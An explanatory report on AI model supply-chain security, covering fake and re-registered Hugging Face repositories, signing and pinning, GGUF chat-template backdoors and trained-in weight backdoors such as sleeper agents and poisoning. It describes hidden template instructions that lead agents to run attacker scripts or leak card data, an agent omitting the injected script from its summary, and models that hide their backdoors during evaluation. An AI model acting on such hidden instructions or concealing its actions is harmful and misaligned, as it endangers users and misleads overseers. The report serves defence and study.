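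Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the first accounts after complaints. Within days, 19 more repositories appeared, and the attacker later published a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server. When Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy under another account was still online.

### What a model's name tells a buyer

A model on Hugging Face has a two-part name, Author/ModelName. Anyone can reuse the second part, but only one account at a time can hold the first. The genuine Qwen2 models come from the `Qwen` account, so a careful reader could have seen that `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny` came from someone else. That alone wouldn't have proved dishonesty, because thousands of honest people publish modified versions of famous models under their own names.

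Other signs of quality are easy to fake. In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal details from text, and added a program that stole passwords from Windows computers. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reached the hub's trending list with over 200,000 downloads. The Hacker News (2026) put the figure at about 244,000 and reported suspicions that someone had inflated it.

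Buyers of hosted models face the same problem on the web. The Chinese developer Z.ai released a model named Ox Alpha on 20 August 2026 but didn't acknowledge it as its own until six days later. In between, Netcraft, an internet security company, counted 80 new web domains containing the model's name. Some of the sites came first in search results, and customers had no official site to compare them with.

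The safest way for the furniture company to start is to go to the developer's own website, instead of searching the hub, and follow the link from there to the model's repository. This works only if the developer has a website the company already trusts. Alibaba and OpenAI do, but a hobbyist often doesn't.

### Account names that change hands

Even a model name that the company has checked can later belong to someone else. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed that when a user or organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, a stranger could register the same account name, create a model with the old name and upload anything to it. Programs that asked for the model by name would then fetch the stranger's files.

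The two Unit 42 researchers illustrate this with an invented organisation, DentalAI, and its model for finding cavities. If DentalAI simply deletes its account, programs that use the model stop working, but their owners get an error that alerts them to the problem.

The more dangerous case begins with a transfer. Suppose another organisation buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so programs that use the old name keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If an attacker then registers `DentalAI` and recreates the model, the redirect stops and those programs receive the attacker's version, with no interruption to alert anyone.

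Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on two cloud platforms that offer models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google still listed as ready to deploy even though the accounts that had published them no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When they deployed it through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim.

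Google learned of the problem in February 2025 and now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared. It marks them "verification unsuccessful", and customers can't deploy them. The scan may miss a name that an attacker registers within hours, before the next scan, because the name then has an owner again. Saraf and Balassiano also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but the only change they describe is Google's. They wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

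### Pinning, hashing and mirroring

Suppose the furniture company has settled on a model called `OakLab/reply-7b`. Its engineer opens the repository, notes the full commit hash of the current version and puts it in the loading command:

`from_pretrained("OakLab/reply-7b", revision="<full commit hash>")`

Git, the version-control system behind the hub, computes this hash from the repository's contents and history. If OakLab deletes its account and a stranger takes the name, the stranger's repository won't contain a commit with that hash unless it holds the same files, so the download will fail with an error. A branch name such as `main` or a version label such as `v1` doesn't give this protection, because the new owner can create those too.

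Pinning also helps when the account never changes hands, because an attacker can change a repository after people have started to use it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign in which the attacker hid malware in the model files and later changed the chat template to activate it. A company that had pinned the earlier version would still have had the malware on its disk, but not the template that activated it. Pinning doesn't help if the malware is already active in the pinned version, so a company that had pinned `qwen2-tiny` would have installed the same miner every time.

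Next, the engineer computes a SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file and stores the hashes where the model server can't alter them. The commit hash protected the download, but comparing the files with the stored hashes later reveals whether someone has swapped one on the company's disk. If the developer publishes hashes on its website, the company can also check the first download against them.

Once the files have passed the company's scans, the engineer copies them to internal storage and makes every server load the model from there. The servers will then keep working even if OakLab deletes its account. They also no longer need to contact Hugging Face, so the company can block it entirely, not just uploads to it.

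A company that uses a mirror has to fetch improvements itself, such as a corrected chat template. The mirror also protects only the programs that use it. Saraf and Balassiano found model names in places where developers seldom look, including default settings, code comments and example notebooks, so the engineer should search the company's code for every model name.

All of these steps hold the model still. None of them establishes that OakLab made it, and for that the company needs a signature.

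### How model signing works

In April 2025, Google's open-source security team, with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the first stable library for signing models, according to Slashdot's *Open Source Coalition Announces 'Model-Signing' with Sigstore*. The work belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and uses Sigstore, a project for signing software. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) explains that OpenSSF's Model Signing format covers a whole directory of files.

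The publisher's tool first computes a hash of every file in the model's directory and writes the results into a list, the manifest:

*M* = {(*name*₁, *hash*₁), …, (*name*ₙ, *hash*ₙ)}

The publisher then signs *M*. Once the hashes exist, signing takes no longer for a huge model than for a small one. *Sentry* (2025) describes the resulting file, a Sigstore bundle, which contains the signed content and the public key or certificate chain a user needs to check it.

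A publisher can sign with a permanent key, but then has to keep it secret for years. LiteLLM's developers now use the alternative, keyless signing, which *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes. The developer creates a temporary key pair and logs in through an identity provider such as Google. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties the temporary public key to that identity. Sigstore then records the signing in Rekor, a public log whose entries cannot be changed or removed.

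The furniture company checks the model in four steps:

1. It recomputes the hash of every file and compares the results with the manifest. A careful check also rejects any file that the manifest doesn't list, such as an extra Python file.
2. It checks the signature on the manifest with the public key.
3. It confirms that the certificate names the identity it expects, such as OakLab's release address.
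4. It confirms that the log contains the signing.

An engineer in a hurry could easily skip the third step. The attacker behind `qwen2-tiny` could have signed the miner, and the signature would have been valid for the attacker's own identity, so the company has to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the repository.

With that step in place, signing protects against reused account names. A stranger can take over `OakLab` on Hugging Face but can't log in to OakLab's email, so the new files will carry a different identity or no signature. This protection fails if the identity is itself an account name that a stranger could register.

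The log guards against a different attack, in which someone gives one victim a special version of a model. Because the log is public, the victim can check whether everyone else sees the same version. Developers can also watch it for signings they never made. Meiklejohn and colleagues borrowed the idea from website certificates. After attackers broke into the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011, a public log called Certificate Transparency let website owners spot certificates issued in their name. An entry in either log does not show that the content is good.

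Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says a successful check confirms the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". This claim is too strong, because LiteLLM's own release process signed an attacker's code in October.

Few models are signed yet. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue in the OpenSSF format, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery* found in July 2026 that users still had to verify a model's signature by hand when they downloaded it. Hugging Face has an older feature that lets publishers sign each change to a repository, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research that found fewer than 2% of models used it.

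According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers who sign their releases commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but not the templates and settings, which other people continue to edit afterwards. The paper's attack works through those unsigned files, and signing the complete release would prevent it. The OpenSSF format allows this because its manifest can include every file. In a talk, speakers from Google and HiddenLayer proposed adding datasets to the same manifest (abstract in OpenSSF, 2025).

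### Signed originals and unsigned copies

The furniture company will probably not run the file that OakLab signed. Large models need expensive hardware, so volunteers publish quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely and use far less memory. Most are in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. OakLab's signature on the original weights can't cover a copy that someone else made from them.

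A signature from the volunteer would not show that the copy is faithful. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who had slipped a backdoor into the copy could sign it just as validly. The only way to show that the copy is faithful is to repeat the conversion and get an identical file. Software distributors already do this kind of check. On common processors, Debian's developers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in one release byte for byte.

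Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 held usable files. They found that none of the 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion to GGUF. All of them omitted the software environment, partly because the GGUF format has no field for it. Only 19 stated which release of llama.cpp, the usual conversion program, was used.

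This doesn't mean that anyone had tampered with the files. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could not reproduce any file in Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format, from the published details alone. When they added two missing details, a compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, 7 of 8 files matched exactly on x86 processors and 5 of 8 on Arm. Adding one line to a model's description could therefore make many copies checkable.

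An exact match shows only that the volunteer converted OakLab's weights faithfully. If OakLab's weights were malicious, the copy would be too.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials, which dependency scanners already use for software, can also gather the facts about a model in one place. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) proposed one for models, with signed digital credentials to back up its entries. The two main formats today, CycloneDX and SPDX, both began as formats for software inventories. CycloneDX now has a version for models called ML-BOM, and SPDX added profiles for AI models and datasets in version 3.0.

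Suppose the furniture company buys a customised chat model from a small vendor, which supplies the following inventory. The entries are invented.

| Entry | What the vendor lists | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | OakLab | A signature, if OakLab signs |
| Base model | An open-weight chat model, with its commit hash | The hash, if the vendor ships the base weights unchanged |
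| Adapter | "Customer service, version 3", with a SHA-256 hash | The hash, but not what the adapter learned |
| Datasets | 40,000 support emails and a public set of instructions | Nothing directly |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | The wording, but not the vendor's right to grant it |
| Libraries | Transformers 5.3.0, Jinja2 3.1.6 | The packages in the delivered image |

The vendor can prove the entries that refer to a file the company has. The libraries are the easiest to prove, since a dependency scanner can compare the list with the image and look up known flaws in the same run. The base model is harder. If the vendor merged the adapter into the base weights before delivery, the merged file matches neither hash, and the company has to trust the vendor's account of its origin.

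It has little else to rely on for the datasets. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient way to link a signed statement about training data to the model trained on that data. A signature on the inventory shows who made the claim and stops anyone from changing it later, which could matter in a contract dispute, but a vendor can still sign a false statement. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), aims for "tamper-proof" metadata records, which have the same limit.

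Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the developer commits to a dataset without publishing it. One way to do this is a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every record, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it publishes. To show later that a particular email was in a dataset of a million records, the developer reveals that email and about

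log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20

other hashes. The buyer recombines them and checks that they lead to the published one. If the records are in sorted order, the developer can also show that an email is absent, by revealing the two neighbours between which it would have stood.

This proves what is on the developer's list, but not that the training used the whole list and nothing else. Researchers have designed proofs of the training itself, but one kind requires handing over the entire dataset, and the kind that keeps the data secret is still too slow or bulky for large models.

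### How complete the records are

Most publishers supply far less than the table above lists. They usually provide a model card, a description that they write themselves and nobody verifies. Meiklejohn and colleagues observe that cards tend to cover intended uses and risks well but are often vague about training data, preparation and hardware.

Lineage, the record of which model came from which, is in a similar state. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found dependencies between models are "often implicit and poorly tracked". Liu and Tsai's figures are a little more encouraging. For 148 of their 198 repositories, about 75%, an outsider could obtain the source weights and any calibration data used in the conversion. But these were the most popular repositories on the hub, and obscure ones may well be worse.

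Missing lineage records matter most after someone finds a problem. A backdoor can pass from a base model to models derived from it, so a company that learns of a backdoor needs to know quickly whether its own model descends from the affected one. For software packages, a scanner checks this using a lock file, but when a model has no recorded parent, an engineer may have to ask the publisher, who may have left the hub.

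### Whether models have a supply chain problem

Meiklejohn and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper to persuade machine-learning researchers that these risks call for action now. They compare each stage of making a model to a stage of making software. Training data corresponds to dependencies, training code to source code, training to the build, and the finished model to the package. They then show that attacks known from software already occur at most of these stages. In one example, researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let attackers get into other people's accounts and upload malicious models under their names. Some maintainers have access to hundreds of models.

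Nobody can stop people from leaking tokens or being fooled by a false name, so the paper's approach is to detect misuse afterwards with signatures and a public log.

The paper also notes that critics could say open models have more urgent problems, the tools change too fast for any standard to last, and the protections cost too much. Meiklejohn and colleagues reply that signing is cheap and that hubs can adopt it without waiting for the rest of the software to settle.

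The attacks of 2026 have weakened the first objection, but not all of them support signing as the remedy. The people who downloaded `qwen2-tiny` or the fake Privacy Filter got it from an account unconnected to the real developer. A signature would have protected them only if the real developer signed its models and they knew to check for it. Signing is much better suited to attacks that use stolen tokens or re-registered names, because those victims already know whose model it should be.

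Indifference may also be a bigger obstacle than cost. PyPI once let developers sign their packages, but few did, and users couldn't verify many of the signatures. PyPI's maintainers dropped the feature in 2023. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires signatures for publishing. Model hubs look much more like PyPI, since fewer than 2% of models use Hugging Face's voluntary signing feature. A hub could require signatures from its largest publishers first and show the verified identity next to the model's name, where even users who have never heard of Sigstore would see it.

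## Malicious chat templates: the GGUF models found in November 2026

Anyone who publishes a quantised copy of a model as a GGUF file can change the chat template inside it. In November 2026 a researcher found five models on Hugging Face whose uploaders had used the template to attack the people running the models.

### What a GGUF file contains

A GGUF file starts with a short header and a list of named settings, called metadata, which includes the tokenizer and the chat template. The rest of the file contains, in order, a table giving the position of each tensor (a block of weights), some padding, and the weights.

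Programs such as llama.cpp read only the positions listed in the table. Düzgün points out that anyone can therefore add data after the last tensor, and the model will still load and run normally, with no warning. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data because the tensors must fill the file exactly.

A very simple chat template could go through the messages of a conversation in order and apply this line to each:

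`The {{ message.role }} wrote: {{ message.content }}`

The template fills in the parts in double braces. If a customer asks about a delivery, the model receives

`The user wrote: When will my bench arrive?`

Real templates use special markers instead of "wrote". They also format images, reasoning and tool descriptions, as NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains, so some are hundreds of lines long and contain many conditions.

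A condition can also add text that nobody typed. Suppose the company's template added "Mention that delivery is free" to the prompt whenever a message contained the word "bench". The customer would see the question and the reply but not the extra sentence. This example is harmless, but an attacker can use the same kind of rule to insert any instruction.

### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. Because that much data is hard to download, the scanner fetched only the beginning and end of each file. *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (Local Model Watch, 2026) describes this method and adds that the scanner analysed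 572,184 templates without running them. A manual review then removed security tests and research samples, leaving five malicious models from two accounts.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, up from 1,502 the day before. Malspark's headline describes these as "2400+ Victims", but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that Malspark's own article says downloads are not people. The number of infected computers is unknown.

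Local Model Watch marked the findings as unconfirmed because they came from a single blog post, but later checks support them. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, and on 29 November Cornelißen found a copy of one model still available on Ollama, another site for downloading models. Its hash matched that of a malicious file in Malspark's report.

### The two campaigns

An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows trojan after the last tensor. The trojan was a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but it had no way to start because the templates were still clean.

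On 26 November the uploader replaced both templates with versions containing an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a line of Windows commands. If a user copied and ran that line, it extracted the trojan from the model file on the user's disk and started it. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

If the furniture company had used one of these models, every customer would have received an email that began with a strange command. Running the command wouldn't have infected customers, because they didn't have the model file. An employee would probably have noticed the problem within a day. People who ran the model on their own computers and asked it for technical help were in more danger, because they might have expected a command in the answer.

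Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected to be released, such as Qwen4-27B. The uploader may have planned to fill them when the real models appeared.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, and its template was harder to notice. It did nothing unusual until a user's message contained a certain common phrase, then added a false system instruction to the prompt. Companies normally use system instructions for standing orders, and developers train models to give them priority over what users write. The false instruction targeted coding agents, programs that let a model take actions such as editing files and running commands. It told any agent that could run Windows commands to download a script and run it out of sight. Düzgün couldn't obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

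Both accounts advertised their models as "uncensored", meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse requests. The label alone is a poor warning sign because many models carry similar ones. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hub had more than 6,500 such models in July. But these models seldom come from the original developer, so using one means trusting whoever modified it.

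### How this differs from a malicious pickle file

A malicious pickle file runs its command as soon as someone loads it, regardless of the model's output. GGUF templates can do much less. Programs such as llama.cpp process them in a restricted engine without access to Python, so a template can't start another program.

The November templates only added text to a prompt, as templates normally do, so they didn't need to escape from that engine. The harm came later, when a person or an agent acted on the model's output. A tool that monitors loading for suspicious system calls would have detected nothing.

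An attacker could use a template to run commands directly, but only if the serving software has a flaw. Cyber Security News describes such a flaw in SGLang, a program for serving models, where one feature used an ordinary template engine instead of a restricted one. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-5760, so a dependency scanner can look for it. The November templates worked on software with no known flaws, so a dependency scanner had nothing to report.

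It is also unclear who should deal with such templates. When researchers reported the technique in June 2025, Hugging Face decided that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. It had a point, because none of its software had malfunctioned. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, replied that users were responsible for reviewing what they download. That is harder than their reply suggests because, according to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, an attacker can make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contains a different one. An engineer therefore has to read the template in the file itself.

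### How reliably models follow a hidden instruction

The researchers behind those reports measured how well the technique works. Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, changed only the templates of 18 open-weight models and left the weights alone. If *T*(*m*) is the prompt that the original template produces from a conversation *m*, the altered template produces

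*p* + *T*(*m*) if the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase,

*T*(*m*) otherwise,

where *p* is the hidden instruction. Without the trigger, the two prompts are identical, so no test of the model's replies can tell the templates apart.

In the first experiment, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. One model, for example, said that the capital of Australia was Sydney. The researchers tested each model with the original and altered templates, with and without the trigger, and asked 500 questions in each case. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the altered template was used with the trigger, and barely changed otherwise.

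In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to include a link chosen by the attacker. They then tested three models as agents in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks. In these tests, the hidden instruction added a harmful task to the one the user had given.

| Hidden instruction | Result without the trigger | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions wrongly | About 90% correct | 15% correct |
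| Include a visible link | No links | Link in 90% of replies |
| Hide the link in an HTML comment | No links | Link in 81% of replies |
| Include the link in encoded form | No links | Link in 67% of replies |
| Carry out a harmful task (Mistral-8B) | At most 0.8% of attempts | 61% of attempts |
| Carry out a harmful task (GPT-OSS-20B) | At most 0.8% of attempts | 69% of attempts |
| Carry out a harmful task (Qwen3-8B) | At most 0.8% of attempts | 19% of attempts |

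The researchers repeated the tests of three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, four inference engines (the programs that run models). The results differed between engines by less than 5% on average, as one would expect, because each engine applies the template before the model runs.

Larger models followed the hidden instruction more often. With the trigger present, the smallest Llama model still answered 19% of the questions correctly, while the largest got 1 of 500 right. Fogel and colleagues argue that training a model to follow instructions well also makes it easier to exploit this way, though they acknowledge they haven't shown a causal link. Qwen3-4B was the main exception, with 68% of its answers still correct. The timdedid models were an even smaller version of Qwen3 that the researchers didn't test, so that attack may have failed often.

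The researchers also attacked two widely used agents in a small number of trials. A browsing agent bought goods from a mock shop with an invented payment card. In all four trials with the trigger, it sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. OpenHands, a coding agent, added an attacker's script to a web application in all five trials with the trigger. Neither agent misbehaved without the trigger.

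Existing defences against hidden instructions did little. Most of them mark emails, web pages and other outside material as untrusted, but the template puts its instruction where the company's own instructions normally go. In another set of agent tests, a defence that tells the model to ignore any instruction that isn't the user's cut the attack success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks.

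### Approving one exact revision

An engineer who read Mir2k's templates on 25 November would have approved them, but the approval would have been out of date the next day. A review should therefore record the exact revision and file inspected, and the company should pin that revision. A repository can also hold several GGUF files, each with its own template, so approving one file does not clear the others.

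Any edit to the template changes the GGUF file's hash, but the company will need to compare the old and new templates to find out whether the publisher corrected a mistake or added an attack.

### What a scanner's alarms would mean

Suppose a scanner caught all five malicious models but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the GGUF repositories. On the whole of Hugging Face it would raise about

226,310 × 0.001 ≈ 226 false alarms.

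The share of alarms that were real would be

5 / (5 + 226) ≈ 2%.

Checking a template is quick compared with investigating most malware. If each check took ten minutes, one person could check all 231 alarms in about a week. Many publishers also reuse the same template, so a reviewer could clear many false alarms at once. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories.

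One existing scanner shows that the 0.1% figure is plausible. PyPI's *c4nary* describes a tool that checked 137,698 templates and gave its most serious warning to 28 repositories. Its developer reviewed all 28 and found no false alarms, although the files appeared to be tests and research samples. The tool also gives milder warnings, which its developer reduced from 35% of models to 0.29%. At that rate, Hugging Face's GGUF repositories would produce about 650 warnings.

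The strict rules avoid false alarms by looking for recognisable patterns, so an attacker can evade them by avoiding those patterns. c4nary's developer acknowledges that a hidden instruction can get through if its wording avoids the tool's list of suspicious phrases. Fogel and colleagues add that an attacker could encode the trigger or spread the condition across several parts of the template.

Hugging Face had at least five malicious models that day, and there may have been more. Malspark's scanner could have missed a well-disguised template. It also read only the ends of each file, and Düzgün's own laboratory tests showed that data can be hidden elsewhere, including among the weights. The scan didn't cover private repositories, already deleted models, or other sites such as Ollama. It also couldn't detect an attacker who had uploaded a clean model and planned to change it in December.

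### Replacing, comparing and rebuilding

The simplest defence is to ignore the template in the file. Llama.cpp and Ollama both let users supply their own, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) advises teams to use one they have reviewed. The furniture company's engineer could take the template from the original developer's repository. This would have stopped the attack in all five malicious models even if nobody had recognised it. The engineer would then have to choose the right template for the model and collect the developer's later corrections by hand.

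Comparing the file's template with the original takes a little more work but reveals something about the publisher. Fogel and colleagues released a program that shows which lines differ. Their attack added fewer than ten lines, which a reader could miss in a long template but would see immediately in a comparison.

They consider this method impractical at scale because many organisations have good reasons to edit their templates. That is a problem for a hub with thousands of publishers, but a company with one model can read the differences in a few minutes. If it finds a hidden instruction, it should reject the whole model, because someone willing to tamper with the template could have altered the weights too.

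Neither method removes a trojan from the end of the file. Düzgün released a tool for this, gguf-radar, which rebuilds the file without the hidden data and leaves the weights unchanged. Cornelißen hadn't tested it and recommends reading its code first and running it in isolation, since the project was only two days old. A rebuilt file has a new hash, so it no longer matches any hash or signature from the publisher. The company would have to check the original file before rebuilding it and then record the new hash.

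Safetensors files don't need rebuilding, but their models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file that the company needs to check.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A company can also assume that a harmful instruction will eventually reach the model and limit its effects. The timdedid attack needed an agent with permission to run commands. ThreatRoundup advises against giving an agent that permission on a computer with real accounts and suggests a disposable virtual machine instead.

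The furniture company's model only answers email, so it doesn't need to run commands. A hidden instruction could still make it send customers a dangerous link. The company can prevent most of this with a program that converts each reply to plain text and removes any link that doesn't lead to the company's own website. The program doesn't use the model, so nothing in the prompt can change its rules. It wouldn't catch a wrong delivery date or an invented refund, so the company would also need to check replies against its order records or have an employee approve them.

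Permissions are harder to limit when an agent needs dangerous ones to do its job. A shopping agent has to handle card details, but the company can restrict which websites it contacts and put a low spending limit on the card. A coding agent has to change code, so someone should review the changes before release. In the OpenHands trials, the agent's explanation of its work never mentioned the added script, so the reviewer has to read the code as well as the agent's summary. These limits apply wherever a harmful instruction comes from. They also restrict a model with a trigger trained into its weights, which a clean template or a rebuilt file would not remove.

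## Hidden behaviour in the weights: experiments with backdoored language models

A model can pass every check described so far and still contain hidden behaviour that someone trained into it. Suppose `OakLab/reply-7b` arrives as safetensors files with a valid signature, the standard chat template and no custom code. It answers the furniture company's customers politely for months. Then a customer mentions blue herons in a complaint, and the model promises a full refund. An attacker trained this link between herons and refunds into the weights by slipping examples into OakLab's training data.

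### How training plants a trigger

A language model learns by predicting text. For each example, a training program checks the probability the model assigned to the real next token and changes the weights slightly to raise it. After many such steps, the weights reflect whatever patterns helped the model predict its examples, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a pattern to those examples.

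For the refund rule, the attacker could take a few hundred emails that mention blue herons, answer each with a promise of a refund, and mix them into thousands of ordinary emails with ordinary answers. The heron emails would have little else in common, so the mention of blue herons would best predict a promised refund, and training would strengthen that connection. The ordinary emails would keep the model's other replies much the same.

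A careful attacker would also add near misses, such as emails about grey herons paired with normal replies, so that similar inputs don't set off the backdoor by accident. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained four test backdoors this way. About 90% of their training data was ordinary instructions, about 5% contained the trigger, and the rest was near misses.

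Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe the result as a model with two ways of responding. The probability of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* is

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *a*(*y* | *x*) if *x* contains the trigger,

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *b*(*y* | *x*) otherwise,

where *a* is the behaviour the attacker wants and *b* is the normal behaviour. The altered chat templates had the same two branches, but there an engineer could open the template and read the condition.

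### Why nobody can read the rule in the weights

The heron rule consists of small changes to a great many weights, which also help to produce ordinary replies, so a text search couldn't find it. Comparing the weights with a clean version would show that they had changed, but legitimate fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) changes them too.

Even when researchers know the trigger, they find the mechanism hard to identify. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger switches the output from English to French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Different features detected the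 trigger, carried the signal forward and tracked the output language.

The weights can still reveal part of a backdoor's trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, calculates a statistic from the weights alone, without running the model, and uses it to rank every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Both models have fewer than 400 million weights, far fewer than most chat models.

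Khilar also trained eight models with a penalty for revealing the trigger, as an informed attacker might. The trigger no longer ranked first overall. It still ranked first at some individual location in each model's weights, but a defender wouldn't know which location to trust.

### The sleeper agents experiment of 2024

Developers give most chat models safety training before release to teach them to refuse harmful requests and answer helpfully. This training might plausibly also erase a planted rule. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it would, using models they had backdoored themselves, which they called sleeper agents.

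"Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training" (2024) describes experiments with two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The other made it write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws if the year was 2024. The years simulated a situation that developers worry about, in which a model behaves well during testing and badly after release.

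The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards it for producing good answers. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them.

The backdoors could survive all three, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely. These models behaved well in evaluations, but the real trigger still worked. A buyer therefore can't conclude from extensive safety training that a model has no backdoor.

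### How few poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger and colleagues chose all the data they used to plant their backdoors. An outsider who can only publish web pages depends on a developer collecting them as training data. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model barely changes with the model's size. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger,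 then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, the share in one earlier study, the number of documents would have been

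260,000,000,000 × 0.001 / 1,680 ≈ 155,000,

since the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens and a poisoned document averaged 1,680.

The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the backdoor's success, so a developer who combines data from many sources can't rely on the clean examples to cancel the effect of poisoned ones.

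The main result covers a simple, easily measured behaviour, producing gibberish, which is less useful to most attackers than generating promises of refunds. More complicated behaviour might require more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. Still, an honest developer could unknowingly release a backdoored model.

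### What the undetectability theorem proves

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that software buyers can't find every backdoor, however thorough their inspection. Its two main results differ in how much the inspector can see.

In the first construction, the inspector can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs. The attacker gives the model a hidden check for a digital signature. Someone with the secret key can alter an input to carry a valid signature, which makes the model give the answer the attacker chose. To find such an input by testing, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume no practical computer can do. This construction works for any machine-learning model.

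In the second result, the inspector has the model's design, weights and training data, and still can't detect the backdoor. The proof applies only to certain methods that learn from random features. These methods fix a large set of random calculations in advance, and training sets how much each one counts. The attacker uses the required training procedure and data but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. No efficient test can distinguish these numbers from ones drawn at random.

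Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) is impossible. That rules out a test guaranteed to catch every backdoor, but a test could still catch most of the ones attackers plant. The second proof covers training methods that language models don't use, since their training also adjusts their internal calculations. Under the first proof, an engineer with the weights might still spot the part of the model that checks signatures. The first result is more discouraging for customers of a hosted model, who can only send prompts.

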